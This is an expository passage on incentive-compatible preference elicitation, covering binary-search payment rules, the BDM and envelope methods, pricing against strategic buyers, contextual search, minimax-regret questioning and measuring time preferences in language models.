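Raising the sum one step at a time takes a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, while binary search takes about log(1/ε). The agent has the same incentives under both methods if the payment depends on the final report in the same way. The report isn't always the last sum offered. In a search over seven sums, an agent might accept x₄, then refuse x₂ and x₃. The last question was about x₃, but the report is x₄, so the payment must be based on x₄.

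### What survives of the proof

This result leaves the agent with almost nothing at stake. K times the length of the whole range can't exceed M, and ℓ is the length of the range divided by n, so Kℓ/2M is at most 1/(2n). The payment probability must therefore fall by a factor of at least 2n at every step. With ten steps, the factor is 20. If an agent who accepts the first sum receives it for certain, an agent who reports the sixth receives it less than once in 3.2 million times, and one who reports the tenth less than once in 512 billion times. For the 128 cells of the seven-question search, the factor is 256, and the probability at the cell containing 83 is below 10^(−255). Answering honestly no longer hurts the agent, but it has little reason to answer carefully, because it almost always gets the lottery, or the 100 at date 2, whatever it says.

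The definition of K also needs correcting. Each utility function has its own constant, and Echenique and Prasad define K as the supremum, or upper limit, of these constants. But the proof applies K to every agent, so it needs the infimum, or lower limit. Suppose the range and the utilities both run from 0 to 1, and the family contains a nearly linear utility function, so the supremum is close to 1. Another agent's utility rises by 0.01 over the next step and by 0.40 over the next two. With ten steps, a payment probability that falls by a factor of 22 with each step meets the stated condition. If p is the payment probability one step up, this agent gains 0.01 × p by overstating by one step and 0.40 × p/22, or about 0.018 × p, by overstating by two. It therefore skips a step, contrary to the proposition.

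Using the infimum causes a problem in the paper's example, where utility is x^σ with σ between 0 and 1. On a range from 0 to 1, each agent's constant is σ, so the infimum is 0 and no positive payment probability is small enough. Requiring σ to be at least 0.1 solves this, but the probability must then fall by a factor of 20n at each step.

A third problem affects agents whose certainty equivalents fall between grid points. The proof extends the result to them using λ, the smallest difference in expected payoff between any two reports, over all agents. Suppose the grid points are 10 apart. An agent whose certainty equivalent is just above 40 does best by reporting 50, and one at exactly 50 does best by reporting 60. If payoffs change continuously from one agent to the next, some agent between these two finds both reports equally good, so λ is zero. The extension applies only to agents whose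 certainty equivalents differ by less than a multiple of λ, so it covers none of the agents between grid points. The version published at a 2020 conference has the same payment condition, supremum and λ.

The conclusion still holds, because it can be proved directly without λ. Suppose the infimum, K, is positive, and take an agent whose certainty equivalent is above x_(t−1) and at most x_t. Reporting x_(t+1) gives the agent an expected gain of more than p_(t+1)Kℓ. Any higher report pays with a probability below p_(t+1)Kℓ/2M and gains at most M when it pays, so its expected gain is less than p_(t+1)Kℓ/2. Any report below x_t gives the agent an expected loss. The agent therefore reports x_t or x_(t+1), as the theorem requires.

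For agents whose utility is linear or rises more and more slowly, K is unnecessary too. Compared with reporting x_(t+1), reporting a value k steps higher increases the agent's gain by a factor of at most k + 1. If the payment probability falls by more than half at each step, it falls over k steps by a factor of more than 2^k, which is at least k + 1 and so enough to outweigh the larger gain. This argument covers every σ between 0 and 1, so the stated theorem is true for the paper's example even with the wrong K. Halving reduces the probability much more slowly than dividing by 2n, but with 100 steps the probability in the middle of the list is still about one in 10^15.

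### A general definition of incentive compatible learning

Echenique and Prasad also define the problem for any kind of preference. The analyst asks the agent to choose between pairs of outcomes, forms an estimate of the hidden parameter, and gives the agent whatever it chose in the last question. The procedure must meet two requirements:

- If the agent is truthful, the estimate is within ε of the true parameter, with high probability.
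- Once the procedure has run for enough rounds, no strategy gives the agent an outcome worth more than a small amount τ above what truthful answers would have earned, again with high probability.

The difficulty of learning is measured by the number of questions needed to meet both requirements. The second requirement doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate by itself, because an agent might tell a large lie for a gain smaller than τ.

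One way to meet both requirements is to give every parameter value its own outcome, chosen so that each agent prefers outcomes whose values are closer to its own. The analyst lists values so that every possible parameter is within ε of one of them. The agent compares the first two outcomes, then the winner with the third, and so on through the list. It receives the final winner, so lying can only leave it with an outcome it likes less.

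For an agent with linear utility over two dates, the analyst can use plans that pay 100/√(1 + δ²) at date 1 and δ times that amount at date 2. An agent with δ = 0.83 values the plan for its own δ, which pays 76.9 and 63.9, at 130.0 units, and the plan for δ = 0.94, which pays 72.9 and 68.5, at 129.7.

The drawback is that the list is long. For one parameter between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, it needs 50 plans and therefore 49 comparisons, while binary search over payoffs needs six or seven queries. Three parameters would need 125,000 plans. Echenique and Prasad leave open which further conditions would allow a faster search in general.

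With one parameter, the analyst doesn't need to go through the whole list. The plans for two dates can be put in order, and the agent likes a plan less the further it is from its favorite in either direction. The analyst can ask the agent to compare two neighboring plans in the middle of the list, discard the half on the side of the rejected plan, and repeat. Six comparisons find the agent's favorite among the 50 plans and give δ to within about 0.01. If the analyst pays the agent the plan the search selects, truthful answers are the best strategy, since false ones can only lead to another plan on the list. The payment is substantial, but the agent loses little by being slightly wrong.

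The analyst can find out whether δ is above 0.8 by offering 80 now or 100 next year and paying whichever the agent chooses, but some other facts about an agent cannot be elicited truthfully unless the agent reveals more. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) examines which questions can be rewarded so that truth is optimal without requiring the agent to reveal more. In one application, a surveyor wants an unranked shortlist of the products that a person finds acceptable. Under some natural requirements, the only policies that work are asking for the person's favorite, if any product is acceptable, and asking for the whole set of acceptable products.

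### Paying for honest beliefs

Echenique and Prasad find a faster way to elicit the probabilities that an agent assigns to n possible events than running a separate binary search for each event. In a separate search for the probability of rain, the agent would choose between a reward of 1 if it rains and a sure amount, and the sure amount that made the agent indifferent would equal the agent's probability of rain. Searching separately for every event takes about n·log(n/ε) questions. But if the analyst pays the agent according to the last choice, the agent can pretend to be almost certain of the last event on the list, which raises the sure amount close to 1, and then take that amount.

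Their procedure keeps all the beliefs that fit the answers so far. In each round, it picks two of these beliefs and turns each into a list of rewards, one for every event, using the spherical scoring rule. This rule divides the probabilities by the square root of the sum of their squares. An agent who expects rain with probability 0.6, snow with 0.3 and sunshine with 0.1 would get rewards of 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. Of all the lists the rule can produce, this one has the highest expected value for that agent. The agent chooses one of the two lists, and the procedure discards the beliefs that conflict with the choice. At the end, the analyst observes which event happens and pays the agent according to its last choice.

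If the agent is truthful, the last two lists are both very close to the best one it could have received. No strategy can therefore gain more than 2ε²/n². For three events and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 0.00002 on rewards of at most 1. The number of questions is at most proportional to

n^(3/2) · log n · max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

Echenique and Prasad also prove that, with a slightly stricter tolerance, an agent who chooses the answers that benefit it most still reveals its belief to within ε, with high probability. They call the difference from the simple searches "subpolynomial", but for a fixed τ and small ε the bound is larger by a factor of about √n·log n, and √n is a polynomial factor. The bound still depends logarithmically on precision.

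### Drawing the paid choice independently of the answers

An older method, the BDM mechanism, gives the agent a reason to be honest without such small payment probabilities. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published it in 1964. The agent states the smallest sum it would accept at date 1 instead of 100 at date 2. The analyst then draws a random sum between 0 and 100. If the draw is at least the stated sum, the agent receives the drawn sum at date 1. Otherwise, it receives 100 at date 2.

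The stated sum determines which option the agent gets but doesn't affect the size of the draw. An agent with an indifference point of 83 who states 94 gets the later payment whenever the draw is between 83 and 94, even though it would have preferred the draw. It earns an average of 84.4 in date 1 units if it reports truthfully and 83.8 if it overstates.

The analyst can combine this payment rule with binary search. The seven answers narrow the agent's threshold to a single cell, and the analyst then draws a sum. If the sum falls outside that cell, the analyst uses the threshold to choose for the agent. If it falls inside, the analyst asks the agent about that sum directly. Truthful answers are optimal regardless of how earlier answers affected later questions. The method uses the log(1/ε) questions that Echenique and Prasad wanted and gives the agent a real chance of receiving either payment.

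But the incentive to be precise is weak. An agent who misstates its threshold by e units loses e²/200 on average, so a mistake of one dollar on a payment of $100 costs half a cent. A person who finds the decision tiring may not think avoiding that loss is worth the effort.

People also find the BDM mechanism hard to understand. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes growing experimental evidence that the values people state depend on the distribution from which the analyst draws the price, even though that distribution should be irrelevant. One explanation is that the procedure temporarily changes people's preferences, so they report a different value from the one the analyst wants to measure. Horowitz (2006), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible*, also disputes the theoretical guarantee.

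### Sealing the paid choice in an envelope

Prince, the method of Johnson and colleagues, lets participants see that their answers cannot change the choice they will face. Before the first question, each participant draws a sealed envelope containing one complete choice, such as 90 now or 100 next year, and keeps it throughout the experiment. The experimenter asks for instructions about which option to pick from the envelope, instead of asking what the participant would prefer in an imaginary situation. At the end, the experimenter opens the envelope and follows the instructions.

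For the seven-question search, the analyst could prepare 127 envelopes, one for each sum the search might offer. The agent's seven answers determine what to do with each envelope, including the 120 whose sums the analyst never asked about. The next table compares this payment rule with others for the agent with δ = 0.83.

| What the analyst pays | Average value if truthful | Average value if the agent refuses four offers, then takes three |
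|---|---|---|
| One of the seven questions, at random | 83.9 | 88.4 |
| The last question | 83.6 | 94.5 |
| The final report, with a probability that falls 256-fold per step | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| One of 127 envelopes, drawn in advance | 84.4 | 83.8 |

Other adaptive experiments can generate questions that the experimenter did not foresee, so the answers may not settle the choice in the envelope, in which case the participant chooses on the spot. Participants may also realize that such a question could not be in any envelope and stop taking it seriously. Johnson and colleagues therefore describe the envelopes' contents loosely enough that any question might be the real one.

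The experimenters tested the adaptive version on 80 students in Rotterdam, measuring how the students valued money. The students could see that each answer became part of the next question. The experimenters picked nine students for real payment. For eight of them, earlier answers settled the choice in the envelope, and the ninth chose on the spot. The students' utility for money was close to linear, as in the experiments with convex time budgets.

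In another experiment, 51 students made choices under either Prince or the usual random payment. They chose twice between the same two lotteries, one of which was better in every respect, though the wording made this hard to notice. On average, students picked the worse lottery 1.42 times out of two under random payment and once under Prince. The researchers also compared choices in five other problems with those from an earlier study in which each person made a single real choice. On all five, choices under Prince were closer to these single choices than choices under random payment were. However, the groups had only about 25 students each, and two of the seven payment methods in the earlier study came closer than Prince.

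These comparisons used fixed questions, so they don't measure how many people would have manipulated an adaptive search, but they do suggest that students understood the envelope better. Prince and random payment are equivalent for a perfectly calculating agent facing fixed questions. The main practical drawback of Prince is having to prepare the envelopes for each session.

### Waiting before using the answers

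An analyst who deals with the same agent repeatedly may be unable to draw in advance the one choice that will count, because every choice takes effect. For instance, a seller sets a price in each round, and the buyer either buys or refuses. The seller wants to learn how much the buyer values the product and then charge slightly less than that.

Plain binary search fails when buyers answer strategically. A buyer who values the product at 0.83 may refuse prices of 0.50 and 0.25 to persuade the seller to charge 0.125 from then on. Over N rounds, the seller loses an amount proportional to N compared with a seller who knew the value from the start. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) therefore calls binary search "too aggressive".

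The seller can take advantage of the buyer's impatience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study an agent who discounts each round by a factor γ, either from impatience or because it may not be there for the next round. If the analyst waits D rounds before using an answer, a lie can affect only payoffs at least D rounds away. When each payoff is between 0 and 1, everything from that point on is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to the agent now. The agent won't give up more than this amount today to influence the future. To keep it below ε, the analyst needs to wait

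D = T_γ · ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ)

rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds. With γ = 0.99, it is 922.

The buyer may still lie when the price is within ε of its value, because such a lie costs almost nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore adapt binary search so that it never relies on those answers:

1. Set ε to a quarter of the width of the current bracket and offer the midpoint as the price.
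2. If the buyer buys, move the lower end of the bracket up to ε below the price. If the buyer refuses, move the upper end down to ε above it.
3. Charge a price safely below the buyer's value for the next T_γ·ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, and then return to step 1.

Each question leaves three-quarters of the bracket instead of half. Narrowing the bracket from a width of 1 to 0.01 therefore takes 17 questions instead of seven, and with γ = 0.9 the waits between them total more than 900 rounds. The seller keeps selling during those rounds, so the delay costs little revenue. The total loss over N rounds grows in proportion to log N + T_γ·log T_γ.

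*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) gives an earlier method, which starts at the highest price and lowers it by a fixed proportion after each refusal. A buyer who has accepted a price has no reason to refuse it later. The loss grows in proportion to T_γ√N. With a million rounds and γ = 0.9, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants, compared with about 37 for the delayed binary search. But the earlier method doesn't require the seller to know γ. Haghtalab and colleagues can also handle an unknown γ by running several searches in parallel with different delays, though this increases the loss.

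Neither method works if the buyer doesn't discount at all. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), every pricing algorithm then loses an amount proportional to N.

For the same reason, delays offer little protection when an analyst measures a discount factor in a single sitting. An agent with an annual δ of 0.83 discounts by only about one part in 2.8 million per minute, so waiting a few minutes before using an answer hardly weakens the incentive to lie. If the questions came a year apart, γ would equal δ, and the analyst would need a delay of 38 years to keep the agent honest to within 0.01. Delays are more practical in settings such as online advertising, where purchases come quickly and a buyer may leave at any time.

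## Learning several values at once

Most of the searches so far have been for a single parameter, and Chase and Prasad state their query guarantee only for families with one parameter. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two, the discount factor δ and the present-bias parameter β. The analyst can find both with two searches in the same sitting.

Each search fixes 100 units at the later date and varies the earlier sum. The ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier date's is δ for dates 2 and 3, because β cancels, and βδ for dates 1 and 2. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives β.

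Let d′ be the estimate of δ and p′ the estimate of βδ, and suppose each is within h of the truth. The error in β is then

p′/d′ − β = [(p′ − βδ) − β(d′ − δ)] / d′

The first bracket is at most h in size and the second at most βh. Since d′ is at least δ − h,

|p′/d′ − β| ≤ (1 + β)h / (δ − h)

For β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 and h = 0.005, the bound on the error in β is 1.7 × 0.005/0.945, or about 0.009. The error gets this large only if the two estimates are wrong in opposite directions, for example if the analyst finds 0.670 instead of 0.665 for βδ and 0.945 instead of 0.95 for δ. If both estimates are too high by 0.005, the error in β is below 0.002. For this agent, seven queries per search on a range of 0 to 100 give estimates of 0.668 for βδ and 0.949 for δ, so the estimate of β is 0.704.

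Impatient agents are harder to measure. With δ = 0.2, the bound rises to 0.044, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. The analyst therefore has to assume a lower limit on δ, much as they must assume an upper limit on α for hyperbolic discounting. Slight present bias is also hard to detect, because an agent with δ = 0.95 and no present bias (β = 1) can produce an estimate of β anywhere between 0.99 and 1.01.

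### Weighing several goods

The same approach works for an agent who values a bundle as a weighted sum of m goods. Suppose the agent values a bundle of rice, beans and oil at w₁ times the kilograms of rice, plus w₂ times the kilograms of beans, plus w₃ times the kilograms of oil. Doubling all three weights changes none of the agent's choices, so the analyst can learn only the ratios of the weights from those choices. The analyst sets one good's weight to 1 and runs m − 1 searches, one for each of the other weights.

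The choice of unit matters. Suppose the analyst uses rice as the unit, and searches for the amount of beans, and then of oil, that the agent values as much as 1 kg of rice. The agent in fact values beans and oil equally, and each search is accurate to within 0.005 kg.

| Value of rice relative to beans or oil | Amount of beans or oil worth 1 kg of rice | Most by which beans may wrongly appear more valuable than oil |
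|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 kg | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 kg | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 kg | 22% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 kg | 200% |

An error of 0.005 kg hardly matters when the true amount is 0.5 kg, but it is half of the true amount when the true amount is 0.01 kg. Varying the amount of rice against 1 kg of beans would avoid this problem, but the offers would have to reach 100 kg in the last row, and no upper limit is high enough if rice might be worth nothing.

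It is better to use the most valuable good as the unit. The analyst can find it with m − 1 comparisons, each between a kilogram of one good and a kilogram of another, keeping the winner each time. Every other good is then worth between 0 and 1 kg of the unit good. For ten goods and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes nine comparisons and nine searches of six queries each, or 63 queries in total. Extending the counting argument from one parameter to nine shows that no method could replace the 54 search queries with fewer than 51.

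This assumes that the value of one good doesn't depend on the others. If beans are worth more to someone who also has rice, the analyst can write the value of a bundle as a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of goods. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) develops questions for this model. Local questions about a single group provide most of the information, but the analyst also needs some global questions about complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale.

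### Agents who accept or reject lotteries

The agents that Choo and colleagues study only accept or reject a lottery over m options, according to whether its expected score reaches their threshold, and never compare two bundles. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, give the example of a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2 percent of risky prompts and refuses 12 percent of harmless requests. The lenient version gives harmful replies to 1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 2 percent of harmless requests. A safety team allows at most 0.5 percent harmful replies, and a hospital allows at most 9 percent refusals. Neither version meets both limits, but sending between 62.5 and 70 percent of conversations to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one does.

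To learn where one agent draws the line, the analyst first asks about each option alone, and then runs binary searches on mixtures of a rejected option and an accepted one. Suppose an agent scores three options at 0.2, 1 and 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.7. It accepts only the second option. In a mixture of the first and second, it starts to accept when the second has a share of 0.625, and in a mixture of the third and second, when the second has a share of 0.4. These two points fix the whole boundary. Writing x₂ and x₃ for the shares of the second and third options, the agent accepts exactly when

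1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1

The scores remain unknown. An agent with scores of 0, 1 and 0.375 and a threshold of 0.625 gives the same answers, because adding a constant to all the scores and the threshold, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the answers. The answers can fix all but two of the agent's m + 1 numbers (m scores and a threshold), so m − 1 searches are again enough. If all scores and thresholds are multiples of ε, the number of queries per agent is at most proportional to m·log(1/ε). With ten options and steps of 1/32, this comes to 109 queries per agent.

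Finding a lottery that all n agents accept may not require learning every agent's boundary. Choo and colleagues' algorithm proposes a lottery that fits the boundaries learned so far and asks the remaining agents whether they accept it. If one rejects it, the algorithm learns that agent's boundary and proposes again. The worst case is still n² + nm·log(1/ε) queries, up to a constant factor. A randomized version learns the boundaries of a small sample of agents and gives more weight to agents who reject the resulting proposals. When agents greatly outnumber options, it learns only a tiny fraction of the boundaries in expectation, though it must ask every agent at least one question.

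For some agents, infinitely many boundaries fit the answers. An agent with a threshold of 1 that scores the three options at 1, 0.9 and 0 accepts the first option alone and rejects every mixture. An agent with the same threshold and scores of 1, 0 and 0.9 does the same. For either agent, both searches end at the edge of their range, a share of 1 for the first option. Yet a lottery with 90 percent on the first option and 10 percent on the second falls short of the threshold by 0.01 for the first agent and by 0.1 for the other. Teh and Goldberg show in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* that this happens when an agent rejects at least two options and only just accepts the rest.

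The ambiguity is harmless if the analyst wants a lottery that everyone accepts, since the answers still determine which lotteries everyone accepts. It matters when the requirements conflict and the analyst wants to keep the violations small. In the chatbot example, a regulator who allowed only 0.3 percent harmful replies would require the strict version for at least 87.5 percent of conversations, more than the hospital's limit permits. Teh and Goldberg suggest assuming the largest violation consistent with each ambiguous agent's answers. They prove that no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited queries.

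The analyst could instead minimize the number of agents who reject the lottery. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard even when the analyst knows every boundary, but random sampling gives a good approximation. The sample needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the population. In simulations with 500 agents, the number who rejected a lottery based on 120 randomly chosen agents exceeded the minimum by fewer than ten on average. If the analyst chooses whom to ask by a fixed rule and there are three or more options, the agents left out may all reject the lottery even when another would have satisfied them.

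### When the analyst cannot choose the direction

All these methods let the analyst vary one good or one option at a time, but a home seller can choose only the price, because each home comes with its own size, location and condition. If buyers value a home at a weighted sum of its features, a sale shows only that this sum is at least the price. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) calls this problem contextual search and treats it as a many-dimensional version of bisecting an interval; with one feature, the problem is ordinary binary search.

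Halving the set of possible weights works in one dimension but can be useless in two. Suppose the first weight lies between 0.50 and 0.51 and the second between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs form a thin rectangle. A question that narrows the first weight to between 0.500 and 0.505 removes half the area, but leaves the seller about as uncertain as before about a home whose price depends mainly on the second weight.

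Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, count the predictions that miss the true value by more than ε. An algorithm that always cuts through the center of the remaining set can make on the order of d² such mistakes, where d is the number of weights. Their algorithm sets aside the directions in which the set is already narrow and measures progress only in the others, so it makes at most on the order of d·log(d/ε) mistakes. Little improvement is possible, because homes that each have a single feature would require d separate binary searches.

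Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*, add up the sizes of the errors instead of counting the large ones. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the weights and a measure of its uncertainty in each direction, and sets the price half that uncertainty above or below the expected value. The total expected error over any number of rounds is at most proportional to √d, where d is the number of weights. This is the best possible limit, and it improves on the previous best, which was proportional to d·log d. Ignoring constants, the limits for 100 weights are 10 and about 460.

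Wrong answers are as dangerous here as in plain binary search. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind permanently discard possible weights, so they can tolerate very few wrong answers. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) presents the first algorithms for contextual search that tolerate answers corrupted by an adversary.

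Contextual search guarantees good prices for the homes that come up, but it doesn't guarantee that the seller learns the weights. If no home for sale has a garden, the seller may price every home correctly and never learn what a garden is worth.

### Stopping once the decision is settled

An analyst who only needs to choose on the agent's behalf can often stop asking questions long before learning the values. Suppose a patient can have a treatment that gives partial relief for certain, or one that gives full relief with probability 0.3 and none otherwise. Let full relief have a utility of 1, no relief a utility of 0, and partial relief an unknown utility u.

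The analyst can measure u with standard-gamble queries, in which the patient chooses between partial relief for certain and a gamble with probability l of full relief and 1 − l of none. The patient is indifferent when l = u, so binary search on l finds u. But the choice of treatment depends only on whether u is above or below 0.3, so a single query at l = 0.3 is enough to make it, even though u could still be anywhere in a wide range.

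With many outcomes and decisions, the best question is harder to identify. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose questions by their effect on regret, the utility lost by not making the best decision. The analyst finds the largest regret each decision could have under any utilities compatible with the answers, then recommends the decision for which it is smallest. That decision's largest regret is called the minimax regret. Before any questions, the certain treatment could lose up to 0.3 (if u = 0) and the risky one up to 0.7 (if u = 1), so the analyst would recommend the certain one. If the patient then preferred the gamble at l = 0.5, u would be at most 0.5. The risky treatment could then lose at most 0.2, while the certain one could still lose 0.3, so the analyst would recommend the risky one instead. Questioning stops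 when the minimax regret is small enough.

Wang and Boutilier tested several ways of choosing the next question. Judging each question by the less helpful of its two answers worked badly. In simulated auctions with eight possible outcomes, this method found no more useful questions after at most five, because every remaining question had an answer that would leave the regret unchanged. Weighting the two answers by their probabilities worked much better. The average minimax regret fell below 0.1 after 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. The actual loss from the recommended decisions was lower than these guarantees, falling below 0.1 after five questions and near zero after 20.

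The guarantee is easy to achieve in a problem this small. Forty questions are enough to halve the range of each of the eight utilities five times, and choosing by the midpoints would then lose at most about 0.03. Selecting questions by regret helps more when there are many outcomes. Wang and Boutilier also simulated travelers choosing among 20 flights with 64 possible outcomes, where asking about each outcome just once would take 64 questions. With fairly accurate prior information about the travelers' utilities, the recommended flight was the best one within four questions in every run.

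*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar difference between theory and practice. Always halving the widest remaining range had the best theoretical guarantee, but asking about the values most relevant to the current recommendation took far fewer questions in the experiments.

### Gambles and pairwise comparisons

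Reward functions are another set of values to learn from people. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, ask a person whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some number, and show how to rephrase this question as a standard gamble. They also mention asking people to compare whole policies or sequences of actions. Pairwise comparisons of this kind have since become the usual way to train language models on human preferences, with a person seeing two replies and picking the better one.

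An analyst can't find an indifference point by asking someone to compare two fixed replies, because there is nothing to adjust. Suppose one person gives three replies utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the replies in the same order, so the analyst couldn't tell them apart by having them compare the replies, even if they never made an error. A single standard gamble at l = 0.5 would be enough, because the first person would choose the middle reply and the second would choose the gamble.

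Reward learning usually gets around this by assuming the logit choice rule and inferring the difference in reward from how often people choose each reply. The estimate therefore depends on why people disagree. A small but obvious difference is overestimated because nearly everyone chooses the same reply, while an important difference that is hard to spot is underestimated. A standard gamble measures the size of the difference directly, but requires the person to imagine a lottery over replies and to follow expected utility theory.

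A standard gamble sets an upper or lower limit on one utility, so the possible utilities always form a box, and Wang and Boutilier can therefore compute the best next question quickly. A comparison shows only that one utility is above another, which cuts the box at an angle. Accept-or-reject questions can sometimes serve the same purpose as comparisons. For example, Teh and Goldberg cite 2026 work by Neoh and colleagues that selects a small group of AI systems from either kind of feedback. None of these questions puts different people's utilities on a common scale, since each person's utilities can be stretched or shifted without changing any answer.

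### Preferences that have no indifference point

All these methods assume that enough of one feature can make up for a loss of another. Lexicographic preferences violate this assumption. An agent with such preferences compares options on the most important feature first, and considers the next feature only to break a tie.

Suppose an agent prefers any payment now to any payment next year. In the search from the worked example, with 100 units next year and offers between 0 and 100 now, this agent accepts all seven offers. The bracket narrows to between 0 and 0.78, so the analyst estimates δ at 0.004. An agent that always takes the larger sum, and looks at the dates only when the sums are equal, refuses all seven offers, so the analyst estimates its δ at 0.996.

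A bracket at either end of the range may mean that the agent always takes the earlier payment or always takes the larger sum, which the analyst can check with a more extreme question. An agent with δ = 0.004 would value 10,000 next year at 40 now, so it would wait rather than take 1 now, while an agent who always takes the earlier payment would take the 1. To test for an agent who always takes the larger sum, the analyst can lengthen the delay. With δ = 0.996, 100 units in 100 years are worth about 67 now, so an exponential agent would take 80 immediately, while the lexicographic agent would still wait. These tests can rule out any particular δ, but no finite number of them can rule out every δ between 0 and 1.

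A lexicographic preference can also produce a threshold in the middle of the range, where nothing looks wrong. Suppose an agent puts rice first and uses beans only to break ties. The analyst offers a choice between 1 kg of rice with 2 kg of beans and a varying amount of rice alone. The agent takes the rice alone only when it exceeds 1 kg, so the search converges to 1 kg and the analyst concludes that beans are worthless to the agent. The analyst can detect the mistake by offering 1 kg of rice with or without the beans. The agent takes the beans, although any extra rice, however little, would have outweighed them.

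Incomplete preferences cause a different problem, because for some offers the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other. A committee that acts only when all its members agree can have such preferences. For example, if its members discount exponentially, with values of δ from 0.7 to 0.9, they all prefer 100 next year to any sum below 70 now, and they all prefer any sum above 90 now to 100 next year. For sums between 70 and 90, the members disagree, so the committee can't rank the two options.

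The result of the binary search then depends on how the question is worded. If the analyst asks whether the sum now is at least as good as 100 next year, the committee says yes only if the sum is 90 or more, and the estimate of δ is about 0.90. If the analyst asks whether 100 next year is at least as good as the sum now, the committee says yes only if the sum is 70 or less, and the estimate is about 0.70. If the committee must choose and tosses a coin whenever it is divided, the estimate is a more or less arbitrary number between the two. The second offer, 75, is inside the band, so whether the search ends above or below it depends on a single coin toss.

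Running the search with both wordings reveals the band, so the analyst can report a range for δ instead of a single value. An agent may also produce a wide band by calling close offers equal, so a wide band doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete. Adding a small amount to one option helps to distinguish the two cases. An agent that is exactly indifferent between 80 now and 100 next year will prefer 81 now to 100 next year, while the committee remains divided at 81 and at 85.

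People who are reluctant to give up what they already have can produce a similar band. Someone with a δ of 0.794 who demands a premium of about 13 percent for any exchange would sell the 100 due next year only for 90 or more now, and would buy it only for 70 or less, just like the committee. Asking about a second delay distinguishes the two explanations. With payment in two years, the person's band runs from about 56 to 71, and the committee's from 49 to 81.

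## Finding indifference points in language models

The agent in a search can also be a language model, a program trained to predict text. The analyst describes two options, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. The analyst then swaps the options and asks again. A model that prefers one option should change its letter. If it gives the same letter both times, the order of the options decided the answer.

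Listing the options in only one order can give a misleading picture of a model's preferences. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94 percent of the time when it was listed second, but only 17 percent of the time when it was listed first. Pooling the two orders gives 55 percent, which looks like near-indifference, although the model mostly picked whichever option came second. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment 96 and 92 percent of the time in the two orders, so order hardly mattered.

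Running the whole search once with each ordering of the options avoids this problem. If the two searches end at different sums, position outweighs value in the model's choice for every offer between those sums.

### Reading indifference from a model's scores

Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and inspect their calculations. With these, the analyst doesn't have to rely on the letter alone. Before it produces a token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The gap between the scores of A and B fixes the odds between them:

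odds of A over B = e^(gap/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how random the output is. At τ = 1, the model picks A over B 88 percent of the time when the gap is 2, and half the time when the gap is zero. The model is therefore indifferent when the gap is zero, and the analyst can observe this without asking the question repeatedly.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat the model's token scores as utilities. They prove that sampling a token from them is the same as adding a random shock to each score and taking the highest total, which is how economists derive the logit choice rule for people. Economists have to estimate people's utilities from many choices, but they can read an open-weight model's scores after running the question through it once.

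The scores also include a bonus for position, which the analyst can remove by swapping the options. Suppose A outscores B by 1.9 in the first order and by 0.9 after the swap. Half the difference between these gaps, 0.5, is the preference for the option originally labeled A. Half their sum, 1.4, is the bonus for being listed first. This correction works if the bonus is the same in both orders.

Score gaps could also shorten the search, because they show both which side of indifference an offer is on and how far away it is. Suppose a later payment of 60 gives a corrected gap of 2 in favor of the immediate sum, and a later payment of 75 gives a gap of 1 in favor of waiting. If the gap changes linearly with the payment, it reaches zero at 70, so the analyst can try 70 next instead of the midpoint.

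Many companies don't reveal these scores, so Buchanan and Foster had to ask OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each question 20 to 50 times and count the answers.

### Discount rates from a questionnaire and from binary search

Goli and Singh reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a lexicographic preference for earlier rewards, meaning it preferred the earlier reward regardless of the amounts. They also reported that GPT-4 discounted the future more steeply than people do.

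Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the reverse when they gave newer models a standard questionnaire. Its 27 items each offer a smaller sum today or a larger sum later. The score is k, the hyperbolic discount rate per day with today as date 0. At indifference,

k = (later sum / immediate sum − 1) / delay in days

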